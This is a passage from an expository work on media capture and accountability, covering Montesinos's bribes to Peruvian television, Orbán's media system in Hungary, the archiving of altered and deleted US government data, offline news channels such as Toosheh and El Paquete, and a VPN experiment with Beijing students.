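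Montesinos controlled the state channel and bought all five private broadcasters and one of the two cable news stations. He did not buy the other, Channel N. Most Peruvians could not afford its monthly fee, and it had only tens of thousands of viewers. It belonged to *El Comercio*, a financially sound newspaper that one family had controlled since 1898, and its owners may have valued their reputation too highly to sell. Montesinos also seems to have thought that small audiences didn't matter. On one tape he dismissed *El Comercio* and its print run of 80,000, and said he worried instead about Channel 4, which reached two million people.

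### The tape on Channel N

For a time, he seemed to be right. When the opposition presidential candidate Alberto Andrade gave a press conference, Montesinos boasted that no television channel had shown it and that it "never existed". Channel N had broadcast it, but this apparently did not trouble him.

On 14 September 2000 an opposition congressman, Fernando Olivera, held a press conference in a Lima hotel and played a videotape that someone had taken from Montesinos's office. It showed Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to support the president. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down and warned them that if he was finished, so were they. Channel N showed the tape repeatedly, and then the channels Montesinos had bought began showing it too.

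McMillan and Zoido suggest that the owners broke with Montesinos because too many people had already seen or heard about the tape. Kouri probably helped spread the news by going on television to say that the money was a personal loan. The channels Montesinos had bought could help him hide a secret, but they were of little use once viewers had learned it elsewhere. The government soon collapsed. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax, Venezuelan authorities arrested Montesinos, and more than 1,400 Peruvians faced criminal charges.

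Channel N could not have informed the whole country, but it kept the story in the news long enough to change what the larger channels stood to gain from silence. It also had much better material than it had with Andrade. Many Peruvians already suspected that the government was corrupt, and the tape, which Montesinos himself had recorded, proved it. The timing mattered too, because the tape came out less than four months after an election that many people believed the government had rigged.

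### What the bribe prices can show

McMillan and Zoido conclude from the size of the bribes that the news media were the strongest check on Peru's government. But television owners may have received larger bribes because they were richer than judges. An extra $10,000 a month meant far more to a judge whose salary was a fraction of that than to the owner of a television channel. McMillan and Zoido reply that the channels were heavily in debt, which reportedly made their owners readier to take bribes, so owners in better financial shape would have cost even more to bribe. This answers only part of the objection. Two of the channels owed a bank at least $13 million, and an owner with debts of that size would still need a far larger bribe than a judge for the money to matter.

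McMillan and Zoido use hold-up power to support their case, but it also makes the bribes a less reliable measure of what each institution was worth to Montesinos. If judges were cheap because he could easily replace any one of them, he might still have paid ten times as much for the courts if he had had to. The payments show that silence on television was worth at least $3 million a month to him, but they don't show the most he would have paid for the courts or Congress. The prices are also hard to separate, because his influence over judges helped him control television. A judge took Channel 2 away from Ivcher, and other owners received favours in court as part of their payment. Finally, the largest television contracts covered the months before an election, when news coverage was most valuable.

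Other evidence supports the conclusion better than the prices do. Montesinos said he met the television owners every day at 12:30 to plan the evening news, and he had staff transcribing broadcasts around the clock. His government fell when he lost control of television, even though he had bought a majority in Congress months before.

### Besley and Prat's model of media capture

*Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand* (Besley and Prat, 2006) gives a general model of when a government will buy its media. In the simplest version, a government has done something wrong and *n* media outlets all hold the same proof of it. The outlets that report it share an audience worth *a* in revenue, and those that stay silent earn nothing from the story. Staying in office is worth *r* to the government. Giving an outlet one dollar's worth of benefit costs the government *τ*, which is high where strict laws or the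 risk of prosecution make such favours difficult.

Suppose that every outlet but one has agreed to stay silent. The last one can refuse, report the story alone and take the whole audience, so it will not accept less than *a*. Every other outlet is in the same position, because each knows that the government will pay only if it can silence them all. The government must therefore spend *τa* on each outlet and *nτa* in total. It captures the media if this is less than the value of staying in office:

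*nτa* < *r*, or equivalently *n* < *r*/(*τa*)

Suppose the audience is worth $2 million, the government has to spend $1.50 to give an outlet $1, and staying in office is worth $20 million. Each outlet then costs $3 million, because the government has to pay it as if it were the only one with the news. If there are six outlets, the total is $18 million and the government buys them all. If there are seven, the total is $21 million, so it buys none and the story comes out. If the outlets asked only for the revenue they would have earned by sharing the story, the total would be $3 million however many there were.

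This protection depends on the outlets deciding separately. If three companies own the seven outlets, the government has only three owners to pay, and the cost falls from $21 million to $9 million. Joint ownership is thus a source of common-cause failure, because one payment silences several outlets. An owner with other businesses is also easier to reward, which the model represents as a lower *τ*. Besley and Prat give the example of the carmaker Fiat, whose group controlled two of Italy's top three newspapers until 2003 and could benefit from road building or limits on car imports. If *τ* falls from 1.5 to 1, seven separately owned outlets cost $14 million instead of $21 million, and the government buys them all.

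The model also leaves out some of what happened in Peru. The government in the model can only offer money, whereas Montesinos could take a channel away, and an owner who fears losing everything will accept less money. The model assumes that outlets cannot invent news, but Peru's tabloids ran hundreds of stories smearing journalists who investigated the government. It also assumes that a single honest outlet informs every voter, which Channel N did not do, at least until the other channels followed it.

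Besley and Prat compare their predictions with data from 88 countries. Where the state owned a large share of the leading newspapers, the head of government had been in office for 12.4 years on average, against 5.2 years elsewhere. Where newspaper ownership was concentrated, the average was 10.8 years, against 5.3 elsewhere. They warn against reading this as cause and effect, because rulers who last a long time also have longer to acquire newspapers.

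### Friendly owners and state advertising in Hungary

In the model, voters never remove a government that has captured the media, because they hear no bad news about it. Hungary is a good test of this prediction. Viktor Orbán's government came to control more than 80% of the media, according to the Reuters Institute's *Hungary* (2026). His party, Fidesz, won four elections in a row from 2010 but lost by a landslide in April 2026.

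Orbán's government could legally pay its supporters in the media through state advertising. According to CIMA (2015), an American centre that studies aid to the media, the government used this advertising to support friendly outlets, mainly those owned by businesspeople close to Fidesz. The Hungarian monitoring group Mérték later found that up to 90% of state advertising revenue went to pro-Fidesz outlets, according to ABC News' *Hungarian journalists feel the pressure lifting after Orbán’s defeat* (2026). In the model, this made *τ* low for Fidesz, because taxpayers paid for the advertisements and the party ran little risk of prosecution.

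A pattern like this does not prove that the government was buying anything. State companies might advertise where the readers are, and a conservative owner might support a conservative government without being paid. Szeidl and Szucs (2021), in *Media Capture through Favor Exchange*, tried to separate these explanations by looking at what happened when governments and owners changed. In an earlier version, they found that, compared with private firms, state-owned firms tilted their advertising towards connected newspapers under right-wing governments but not under left-wing ones. After politicians fell out with the investor who controlled the favoured media, the favours stopped in both directions, and his newspaper no longer covered corruption less than an opposition paper did. In the final version, they estimate that owners' own beliefs and the exchange of favours both mattered.

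Ownership also became more concentrated. In 2018 pro-government owners donated their outlets to a single foundation, KESMA, which came to hold several hundred newspapers, broadcasters and websites. Besley and Prat expect foreign owners to be harder for a government to influence because they depend on it less. The number of foreign companies that owned media in Hungary fell from 57 in 2010 to 17 by April 2026. In 2025 the Swiss company Ringier sold *Blikk*, the country's most popular newspaper, to a group friendly to Fidesz.

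The effect on the news was measurable in the 2026 campaign, when ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, timed the political coverage on six television channels. Its *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) reports that on the public channel M1, the government and Fidesz together received about 65% of news airtime and the main opposition party, TISZA, received 29%. The split was 72% to 26% on the private channel TV2 and 80% to 18% on KESMA's Hír TV. All three covered TISZA mostly in a negative tone. But two other private channels, RTL and ATV, were balanced overall, as were most of the news websites ODIHR monitored.

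In Besley and Prat's basic model, a government gains nothing by capturing 80% of the media, since the rest will inform everyone. Partial capture makes more sense if people stick to their own sources. A person who watches only TV2 may never see an investigation on an independent website, and many of those who do see it may have been planning to vote against the government anyway. Partial capture can then work for years and cost less than capturing every outlet. The government still runs a risk, because the remaining outlets are already in place when its supporters start looking for other news.

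### How the opposition reached voters

TISZA's leader, Péter Magyar, had come from within the Fidesz establishment. From February to December 2025, opposition politicians received less than 5% of the airtime on public television's main evening news, and Magyar appeared mostly in a negative light.

He relied on social media and in-person meetings. D-Hub's *Breaking the Spell* (2026) counts more than 700 towns and villages that he visited, sometimes holding over five events in a day. TISZA's supporters also formed more than 2,500 local groups, known as "islands", which campaigned in places where the party had little other presence. D-Hub works with pro-democracy campaigners, so it has some reason to credit campaigning for the result. Still, people who attended an island's meeting could see how many of their neighbours were there, which they could not have seen on a website.

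Fidesz used social media heavily too. Its allies spent 87% of the €10.6 million that went to political advertising on Meta's and Google's platforms in Hungary from late 2024 to September 2025. A company run by a Fidesz ally made AI-generated videos smearing Magyar. These videos appeared an estimated 650 million times on YouTube and Facebook, or nearly 70 times for every person in the country. In October 2025 Meta and Google banned political advertising in Europe. Fidesz politicians then posted twice as much as their opponents, but TISZA's candidates reached two to three times as many people, according to Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026).

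The opposition therefore had a large channel that neither Orbán nor TISZA owned. The advertising ban happened to hurt the party that had been spending the most, but a different decision by the same two American companies could have hurt TISZA just as badly.

Independent journalism in Hungary survived partly on money from its readers. Hungarians can direct 1% of their income tax to a non-profit of their choice. In 2025 Fidesz proposed a bill to fine or ban organisations that received foreign funding, and donations to independent media rose to record levels. The news site Telex and the YouTube channel Partizán received more than any other civic group.

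### The election of April 2026

TISZA won 53.2% of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats on 12 April 2026, with turnout at a record 79.6%. Fidesz won 38.6% and 52 seats, and Orbán conceded within hours. Demeny and Kreko point out in *Waarom Orbáns propagandamachine niet langer werkte*, an article for the Dutch site Joop, that Orbán's media system was still running at full capacity when he lost.

The government could not easily hide much of what angered voters. Prices had risen sharply, public services were getting worse, and the European Union had frozen billions of euros in funding over concerns about the rule of law. People could see the state of their local hospital, and Magyar drew attention to it by carrying a thermometer through hot wards during heat waves. Fidesz campaigned mainly on the danger of war, but the share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46% in 2025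 to 29% in 2026, according to Political Capital. Only 17% of Hungarians said they trusted the news, the lowest share in the 48 markets the Reuters Institute surveyed, and they trusted pro-government brands least. Capturing the media may have made the government less able to persuade voters.

Expectations had also changed. D-Hub argues that many dissatisfied Hungarians had long assumed that Orbán would win again, whatever they did. By 2025, more people expected a TISZA victory than a Fidesz one. Weingast's coordination argument would predict this, but the polls alone cannot show whether the change in expectations won TISZA support or only followed it.

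The election is weaker evidence about conduct that voters cannot see for themselves. Exposing such conduct still depended on a few reporters, and the government could make their work dangerous. Szabolcs Panyi reported that the foreign minister had allegedly passed confidential information from EU meetings to his Russian counterpart. The government filed a criminal complaint accusing Panyi of espionage, and he left for Poland. Police dropped the case two weeks after the election.

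Hungary also had no equivalent of the Kouri tape. Montesinos's payments were illegal and secret, so exposing one of them endangered the rest. In Hungary, the friendly owners and the state advertising were mostly legal and widely known. Researchers and journalists had described the system in detail for more than ten years, and Fidesz had kept winning elections.

After the election, state advertising stopped, and scores of pro-Fidesz outlets and social media influencers cut back sharply or closed, which suggests they had depended more on the government than on their audiences. Magyar's government took office in May and suspended the news on public radio and television, where viewers saw a black screen with an apology for years of lying. The broadcasts resumed after the government replaced much of the management. Under Orbán, Fidesz had nominated every member of the council that regulates the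 media. Under the new rules, the governing party nominates half the members and the opposition parties nominate the rest, but TISZA can use its two-thirds majority to change those rules again.

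## Archives and files that work without the internet, 1996 to 2026

Montesinos kept the recordings that brought him down, but most public bodies are more careful, and they can often edit the records that outsiders use to judge them. The US Department of Veterans Affairs published a dataset on veterans' use of health care in 2022. On 5 March 2025, someone renamed its "gender" column "sex" and changed the title and description to match. The dataset's change log should have recorded this, but it was still empty on 1 May.

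### A fixed copy to compare with

Changes to US federal health datasets came to light because the Internet Archive had saved older versions. The Archive is a non-profit library in San Francisco that has copied web pages since 1996 and shows them to the public through its Wayback Machine. *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government* (Freilich and Kesselheim, 2025) compared the datasets with these saved versions. Of 232 datasets, 114 had changed substantially, according to the main counts quoted in the forum post *July 3 Article in the Lancet* (2025). In 106 of the 114, "sex" had replaced "gender", and only 15 of the 114 carried any note of the change.

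The swap can mislead a researcher, because a column headed "sex" misdescribes the answers if the survey asked people about their gender. But in a quarter of the altered datasets, the new wording made the labels more consistent, because the old ones had used both words for the same data. *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows*, from The Journalist's Resource, reports that the researchers looked for changed words and did not check the numbers. They also had to leave out the many datasets with no archived copy.

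An archive gives the public a fixed record against which to check later claims. Anyone who suspects that a file was quietly altered can confirm it by comparing the archived copy with the current one. The comparison does not show why someone made the change, and here the agencies offered no explanation, although a presidential directive of 20 January had required them to use "sex". Comparing saved copies also works for AI assistants if someone records their answers repeatedly.

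### Hashes and timestamps

An agency accused of altering a file might reply that the archive altered its copy instead. A cryptographic hash, a short number that a computer calculates from a file's entire contents using a public rule, can help settle the dispute. The same file always gives the same number, and a changed file almost certainly gives a different one.

A reader can work out a toy version on paper. It numbers the letters of the alphabet from 1 to 26 and starts with a total of zero. For each letter in the text, it multiplies the total by 7, adds the letter's number and keeps only the last three digits. For the sentence "The test failed", the first three letters take the total to 20, then 148, then 1,041, which becomes 41. The final total is 608. Changing the sentence to "The test passed" makes the final total 451. A reader who wrote down 608 last year can tell that the text has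 changed, even if she kept no copy of it.

The toy rule has only 1,000 possible results, so a forger could quickly find another sentence that also gives 608. SHA-256, a widely used hash, has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, a 78-digit number, and its designers meant finding a match to be impractical. Hash rules become less secure as they age, and in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same hash under an older rule, SHA-1. People who want an archive to last for decades therefore have to recalculate its hashes under newer rules while they still have files they trust.

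An independent party also needs to hold a record of the hash, because an agency that keeps a file and its hash on the same website can replace both. An archive can send the hash to an outside timestamping service, which adds the date and signs the result. A hash can also be published in print. In 1995 Surety, an American company, began publishing a weekly hash, calculated from all the documents its customers had registered, in the classified advertisements of The New York Times. To backdate a document, a forger would have had to change old newspapers in libraries around the world. Such a timestamp proves that a text existed by a certain date, though the text may be much older.

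Neither a hash nor a timestamp can show that the original was true. "The test failed" gives the hash 608 whether or not the test failed. If the Post Office had hashed and timestamped every Horizon balance, changing a branch's accounts remotely without leaving evidence would have been much harder. But the false shortfalls the software produced would have been hashed and timestamped too, and a jury might have found them even more convincing.

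### How LOCKSS finds and repairs damage

A hash can reveal that a file is damaged, but repairing the file takes a good copy. Libraries used to hold many copies of journals. When journals moved to the web, libraries stopped buying copies and began renting access to the publisher's. In response, Stanford University's library developed LOCKSS ("lots of copies keep stuff safe"), which it has been testing and running since 1999.

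Each library in a LOCKSS network runs an inexpensive computer that collects its own copy from the publisher's website. The computer then checks its holdings one bundle at a time, usually a year of one journal. It picks a random sample of the other libraries' computers and sends each a random number generated for that check. Each one adds its own random number, calculates a hash of the two numbers together with each file, and sends the results back as its vote. CLOCKSS, an archive that publishers and research libraries run on LOCKSS software, explains that the random numbers force every computer to read its files again. Without them, a library that had lost the sentence in the toy example but kept the number 608 would still pass.

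The first computer makes the same calculations from its own copy and counts the votes that match. If nearly all match, it waits until the next check. If nearly all differ, it treats its copy as damaged, fetches a replacement from a computer in the majority and counts again. If the vote is split, it raises an alarm so that a person can investigate. A later LOCKSS paper, *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System*, gives 80% disagreement as an example of a majority large enough to trigger a repair.

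The high threshold makes a takeover much harder. Suppose attackers control a third of a large network and a computer polls ten others at random. The attackers have about a 7.7% chance of casting at least six of the ten votes, which under a simple majority rule would let them replace a good copy with a forged one. They have about a 0.3% chance of casting at least eight. If they cast six or seven, they set off the alarm.

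LOCKSS is also deliberately slow, because an archive never needs to change its contents quickly. When CLOCKSS described its network in about 2014, it had 12 computers, each of which checked a given bundle roughly every 100 days, so one of the 12 copies was checked about every eight days. This forces an attacker to keep working for years, which gives people time to notice. *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS* (Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2003) simulated an attacker who suddenly gains control of a third of the computers and never gives up. In the worst case, continued attacks raised the probability that a reader would see a damaged copy by no more than a further 3.5%.

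That result depends on the other two thirds being independent. LOCKSS's *Preservation Principles* warns that giving one organisation, one piece of software or one group of staff control over every copy puts them all at risk of common-cause failure. The voting also protects only what the libraries collected. If a publisher changes an article before any library has copied it, all the copies will agree and the network will preserve the altered version.

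About 80 libraries now belong to the main LOCKSS network, which preserves journals and books. Another network preserves US government documents. The government used to send printed documents to libraries across the country, so an official who wanted to change an old report would have had to recall every copy. LOCKSS's *Digital Federal Depository Library Program* lists 37 participating institutions, including the Library of Congress and two Canadian universities, which American officials would find harder to pressure. The Government Publishing Office cooperates, but LOCKSS describes the network as a grassroots effort with no formal agreement. The network concentrates on the Office's own database, so it does little to protect the datasets that other agencies publish on their websites.

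### The rescue of US government data from 2025

Those datasets came under threat in the first weeks of President Trump's second term. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention removed 203 databases between 21 January and 11 February 2025, according to a paper that Freilich co-wrote. Several groups were already making copies.

The largest effort had begun before the election. Since 2004, libraries and research organisations have copied US government websites around each presidential election. *End of Term 2024 Dataset* (Alam and Phillips, 2026) lists six organisations that took part in the latest round, including the Internet Archive, the University of North Texas and Common Crawl. Between September 2024 and April 2025 they gathered 2.29 million gigabytes of compressed files. Anyone can download the collection, but the published links all lead to one storage account at Amazon, a company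 with large government contracts.

Web crawlers often miss data that sits behind a search form or a download button. Harvard Law School's Library Innovation Lab therefore worked from Data.gov, the US government's catalogue of its public datasets. The lab's *Announcing the Data.gov Archive* (2025) describes a first release, on 6 February 2025, of more than 311,000 datasets totalling 16 terabytes. The lab adds a digital signature to each item so users can check where it came from and whether anyone has changed it. It also published its software so others could make more copies.

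The third group, the Data Rescue Project, does much of its work by hand. It has more than 800 volunteers, mostly librarians and academics, and some work up to 40 hours a week. They upload each dataset they save to DataLumos, a public archive at the University of Michigan, with a description of what it measures. By late April 2026 they had archived more than 3,000 items, according to The Guardian's *The race to save US government datasets before they’re deleted*. One was HIFLD Open, a collection of over 400 maps of hospitals, highways and other infrastructure that emergency workers use in disasters. The Department of Homeland Security took it down in summer 2025, and two outside groups used the volunteers' copy to build a public replacement.

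Most of the data that agencies took down to comply with Trump's first executive orders came back online. The widely reported figure of 3,000 removed datasets came from a drop in Data.gov's catalogue count, which also changes by thousands when agencies reorganise their websites. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do We Track Terminations of Federal Data?* counts only data products for which documents prove that collection or publication has ended, and it had found 28 by July 2026. Hundreds of other datasets continued but had lost some of their contents, most often information on gender identity, sexual orientation, race or ethnicity.

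Archiving has not preserved all government data. The Bureau of Prisons stopped reporting inmates' gender identity overnight, and nobody had archived the report, so outsiders cannot work out how the bureau reclassified people. Lynda Kellam, a founder of the Data Rescue Project, told Newsjunkie that she regarded data from USAID, the foreign-aid agency that the administration closed, as gone. Her volunteers can copy only public data, so they could not save restricted medical datasets, for example.

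An archive also cannot collect next year's figures. US embassies used to measure air quality in foreign cities and publish the results, so residents could check them against what local officials said. Residents cannot use the saved readings to check what officials say in 2027. Private groups can set up their own air monitors, but they cannot replace the National Law Enforcement Accountability Database, which the government shut down, because it gathered misconduct records from inside federal police agencies that private groups have no access to. *Rebuilding GeoHealth* also points out that the law often requires policymakers to use official federal sources, and an independent copy may not count as one.

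Every administration ends some statistics, usually because an industry has shrunk or a method has improved. The Federation leaves out the metropolitan GDP tables that one agency dropped in the period, because the agency explained why and still publishes the county figures. By contrast, a survey of violence against children and young people stopped after its staff lost their jobs, with no notice and no results. The public has to discover an unannounced decision like this before anyone can dispute it.

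### The Internet Archive's weak points

The Internet Archive took part in the End of Term collection and supplied the old copies for the *Lancet* study. Newspapers and courts rely on it too. Its collection passed a trillion web pages in 2025, far more than any other public archive holds. The Archive has itself become a chokepoint, because so much of the public's ability to check old web pages depends on this one organisation.

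In October 2024, a few weeks before the US presidential election, hackers stole the details of 31 million Internet Archive user accounts, and others flooded the site with traffic. The site went offline for several days, and when its Wayback Machine returned, it could at first show old pages but not save new ones. The attackers apparently destroyed none of the stored pages, but people couldn't use them to check claims while the site was down.

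Two lawsuits threatened the Archive's finances. Four book publishers sued over its lending of scanned books and won on appeal in September 2024, and the Archive withdrew more than 500,000 books from lending. Record companies sued over its recordings of old 78-rpm discs, claiming damages that could have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. The two sides settled in September 2025. Neither case concerned web pages, but a ruinous judgment in the second would have damaged the organisation that stores them.

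News publishers have since begun to block the Archive's crawlers because they fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Archive as training data instead of paying for them. Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive* reports that The New York Times told Nieman Lab the Wayback Machine offers "unfettered access" to the newspaper's articles. By April 2026, 241 news sites in nine countries blocked at least one of the Archive's four crawlers, according to an Originality AI analysis reported by The Next Web. Many belong to USA Today Co., the largest newspaper publisher in the United States. In May, a Nieman Lab analysis found more than 340 American local news sites limiting the Archive's access, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026).

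The Guardian lets the Internet Archive crawl its site but keeps its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public pages, according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026). Reddit blocks the Archive's main crawler. Some news outlets that block the Archive still use it in their own reporting (Lozo, 2026).

The publishers have a reasonable commercial complaint, since an AI company that can copy an archive for free has less reason to buy a licence. The Internet Archive's *FAQ* (2026) cites the opposing argument of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that blocking the Archive won't stop AI but will erase the web's historical record. Blocking probably harms oversight most when the blocked sites are local papers. A national newspaper keeps its own archive and has many readers who would notice a missing story, whereas a small-town paper may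 be the only record of what its council did, and its website may disappear if the paper closes.

Publishers could instead let an archive store their articles without showing them to anyone for some years. Some LOCKSS networks already work this way. AI companies could not easily scrape the copies, but a reader who suspected that a newspaper had rewritten a story last month could not see them either. She would have to trust the archive's staff to compare the two versions.

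### Kiwix, El Paquete and Toosheh

Most archives are of little use without an internet connection, and a government that cannot delete a file abroad can still stop its citizens from downloading it. Samizdat got past censors as carbon copies passed from hand to hand. A hard drive holds far more, and its files can be copied exactly, but someone still has to choose them and get them to readers.

Kiwix, a free program that Emmanuel Engelhart and others released in 2007, packs a whole website into one compressed file. English Wikipedia with pictures comes to roughly 100 gigabytes and fits on a memory card. Schools, ships and prisons without internet access use it, often with a cheap small computer that serves the pages to nearby phones over Wi-Fi. In March 2022, when many Russians expected their government to block Wikipedia, people downloaded the Russian version more than 100,000 times in two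 weeks, as Annie Rauwerda reported in Slate. Wikipedia's volunteer editors decide what it contains, and no government can alter a copy that someone already keeps offline. But the latest edition may be many months old, so a copy is better for checking a politician's account of the past than for following recent news.

Cubans have had a much more up-to-date service since around the end of the 2000s. El Paquete Semanal ("the weekly packet") is about a terabyte of foreign films, television series, sport, magazines, software and local advertising. Compilers download or record the material and pass it to distributors, who copy it onto customers' hard drives or deliver it to their homes. According to Celecia Pérez (2020), it cost one to five convertible pesos (then worth about the same in dollars), depending on the day of the week. Distributors at first brought new material every week, and later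 every day to customers who did not want to wait. Downloading a terabyte over a steady connection of 10 megabits a second, which few Cubans had, would take more than nine days.

The Christian Science Monitor's *No Internet in Cuba?* estimated El Paquete's audience in 2015 at tens of thousands of people and perhaps many more. El Paquete is illegal, but the authorities mostly tolerate it, and its carriers protect that tolerance by leaving out pornography and politics. The network they built could have carried evidence of official misconduct into homes all over the island within a week, but it survived because they did not use it for that. Their choice to leave out politics gave the government a form of censorship without inspecting the drives.

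Cuba's telephone company, Etecsa, introduced mobile internet at the end of 2018, which gave many people another source, but it has become unreliable. In March 2026, as the country's energy crisis worsened, Etecsa was rationing connections in time slots, according to elTOQUE's *This Is How Internet Is Being Rationed in Cuba* (2026). People can still use files on a hard drive when they have no connection, although they need electricity to do so.

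Toosheh delivers political news to Iran by satellite television. Satellite dishes are illegal there, yet most households can receive satellite channels. NetFreedom Pioneers, a non-profit founded in Los Angeles in 2012, puts files into a data stream of the kind that normally carries TV pictures and sound. A viewer tunes to the Toosheh channel, records it on a USB stick plugged into the receiver, and opens the recording with an app on a phone or computer. Each package of files holds 1 to 5 gigabytes, and the viewer can copy it for neighbours. Because a dish only receives, the authorities have no signal to trace.

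The Iranian government can jam Toosheh's signal from high antennas, but this takes a lot of power and works only over short distances, so it cannot cover the whole country. Toosheh's operators respond by sending extra data from which the software can rebuild missing pieces. *Stealth Signals Are Bypassing Iran's Internet Blackout* (NetFreedom Pioneers, 2026) reports that this extra data takes about 5% of their bandwidth in normal times and up to 30% during jamming. At 30%, a 5-gigabyte transmission carries only 3.5 gigabytes of files.

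A household can receive Toosheh's files by satellite with a dish and receiver that together cost less than $50, and the files are free. The operators need about $50,000 a month, mostly for satellite time, however many people tune in. Iran's government had tried for ten years to silence the channel and failed. In August 2025, a US budget decision ended the State Department funding that helped pay for the broadcasts, and Toosheh stopped broadcasting to Iran for five months. It was still off the air when the Iranian government cut off the internet on 8 January 2026, and it returned 13 days later with money from private donors.

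NetFreedom Pioneers also decides what goes into each package. During the blackout, it sent first-aid instructions for injured protesters, security software and reports from BBC Persian and other foreign broadcasters. It also sent statements from the US government and from Reza Pahlavi, the son of Iran's last shah and one of several rivals for leadership of the opposition. An Iranian with no other source could learn a lot from such a package, but could not request anything else or send evidence out. The Washington Examiner's *Iran's internet is back, until it isn't* reports that Iran has since restored its connections.

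The group estimated that it had about three million active users in Iran across 2025. For the weeks after January 2026, its projects director, Emilia James, could only estimate "thousands to hundreds of thousands" (quoted in Barfield, 2026, *How Iranians are communicating through internet blackout*). The service would cost less than two cents per person each month with three million users, and 50 cents with 100,000. The estimates are vague because the secrecy that protects viewers from the police also hides them from the operators. In quieter times the packages have included entertainment as well as news, and nobody outside a household can tell which files it opened.

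## When people can reach uncensored news but do not: evidence from China in the 2010s

Unlike Toosheh's operators, two economists in Beijing could see what people did with uncensored material. Between 2015 and 2017, they gave university students free access to the uncensored internet and logged which foreign websites the students visited.

China's filtering system, the Great Firewall, blocked nine of the world's 20 most visited news sites at the time. People can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a computer abroad. VPNs cost from nothing to $25 a month, and no Chinese law explicitly regulated their use when the experiment began. Yet only about 3% of internet users regularly paid for one. The experiment tested whether cost and inconvenience were stopping the rest, or whether they had little interest in reading the blocked news.

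### Free access for students in Beijing

For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) recruited 1,807 undergraduates, most of them from one of China's top universities. They set aside 331 who already used a VPN or similar tool and randomly divided the other 1,476 into four groups. Of these students, 650 received both a free tool and encouragement to read foreign news, 313 received only the tool, 328 received only the encouragement, and 185 received neither.

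The tool was one of the best on sale in China, took less than a minute to set up, and then ran by itself. Even so, only 55% of the students who received it without encouragement activated it. The others had probably seen the offer, because when students won a subscription to a Chinese video service, announced in the same way, 86% activated it within a week.

About a quarter of those who activated the tool made little use of it. Of the rest, fewer than 5% regularly visited foreign news sites. In a group of 313, that means about 172 students activated the tool, 126 used it actively and at most six regularly read foreign news. The active users spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, with Google and YouTube at the top of the list. They may have seen some political news on social media, where encryption hid their reading from the researchers. But they did not spend more time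 on foreign sites when there was more politically sensitive news.

### What four small prizes changed

The encouragement began with two months of newsletters that introduced students to blocked websites, including the free Chinese edition of The New York Times, and pointed out that foreign outlets often reported sensitive events differently. The newsletters had almost no effect on what students read. Over the next two months, the researchers sent four quizzes, each offering $2.50 for a correct answer, which students could find through the newspaper's front page. One asked what share of China's underground water was polluted. Students who had activated the tool now spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the site.

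The quizzes ended in March 2016, but the encouraged students kept reading until the experiment finished in April 2017. Among active users, they spent 6.7 more minutes a week on the site than students who had received only the tool. That is modest, although the newspaper's paying subscribers in the United States averaged only 12.9 minutes. When the free access ran out, 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew it.

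Giving students 18 months of access, worth $450 each at full price, produced almost no readers of foreign news by itself. Adding at most $10 in prizes produced a habit that lasted for more than a year. Yang told the American Economic Association, "We need to tell people where to look," but his results suggest that this is not enough, since the newsletters had already done so. Students kept reading only after the prizes had led them to try the newspaper several times. By the end, they trusted foreign outlets more and thought they had more to learn from them. Chen and Yang accept that habit may also explain part of the change.

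Fear of the authorities could have kept students away too, but a prize of $2.50 would hardly have overcome serious fear. About 69% of the students also said they did not completely trust the central government, and the figure was almost the same when the survey hid individual answers. This evidence is weaker for people who would never have joined such a study.

The final survey took place just after the free access ended, so students could not look up the answers on blocked sites. Those who received both the tool and the encouragement correctly answered 0.9 more of the seven questions about events that domestic media had not reported. They did no worse than the others on events that domestic media had covered. Their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10.

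Their economic forecasts also became gloomier, though not always more accurate. They expected the Shanghai share index to end 2017 at 3,046, about 317 points below what the other students predicted. The index ended at 3,307, closer to the others' forecast.

The news also affected students' plans. Among students who did not receive both the tool and the encouragement, 21.1% planned to apply to graduate schools abroad, and receiving both raised this share by 13.5 percentage points. It did not make students more likely to report voting for local representatives or joining protests, which, unlike leaving the country, require other people to take part.

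### How little the news spread

Chen and Yang also measured how news spread within four-person dormitory rooms. When one student had learned of a sensitive event from foreign news, each roommate was about 12 percentage points more likely to know of it. News of the Panama Papers, a leak of files about offshore companies, spread unusually well. Of the students who had neither the treatment nor a treated roommate, 56% could answer a question about the leak, compared with 78% of those with one treated roommate.

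With a 12% chance of telling each of three roommates, an informed student passes a typical story to 3 × 0.12 = 0.36 roommates on average. At that rate, a story stops spreading unless each informed student can reach more than eight people. The true spread was probably wider, because students also talk to friends outside their rooms, whom the researchers could not observe.

Caution may have kept some students from passing on what they read. An earlier draft by Chen and Yang reports that the authorities had prosecuted people for spreading blocked material to large groups, but had not charged anyone for browsing blocked websites. Even so, an experiment at Harvard found that politically neutral information passed between students at a similar rate, about 10%. People in any country may repeat only a small part of what they read. In Beijing, students who knew about censored events also tended to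 assume that others already knew, and students who hadn't heard of the events did not know what to ask.

Chen and Yang used their results to simulate what would happen if every student had free access. The share who knew about the Panama Papers rose by only 3 percentage points. Adding the encouragement raised it by another 30 points, to 98%. The simulation used a story that spread well and assumed that the government would not respond, so 98% is probably too high.

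### The Instagram block and the difference friction makes

In late September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram, which had worked normally in mainland China until then. Its users started looking for VPNs without being offered prizes. By 30 September, four of the 50 most popular free apps in China were VPNs, according to ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram*. At one point, members of an online forum were posting several new VPN tutorials every minute.

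The block still stopped many people from posting to Instagram. In a sample of location-tagged posts, the number of people posting from mainland China fell from about 6,400 a day to 3,400. Those who stayed had typically received more likes and comments before the block, so they had more to lose by leaving.

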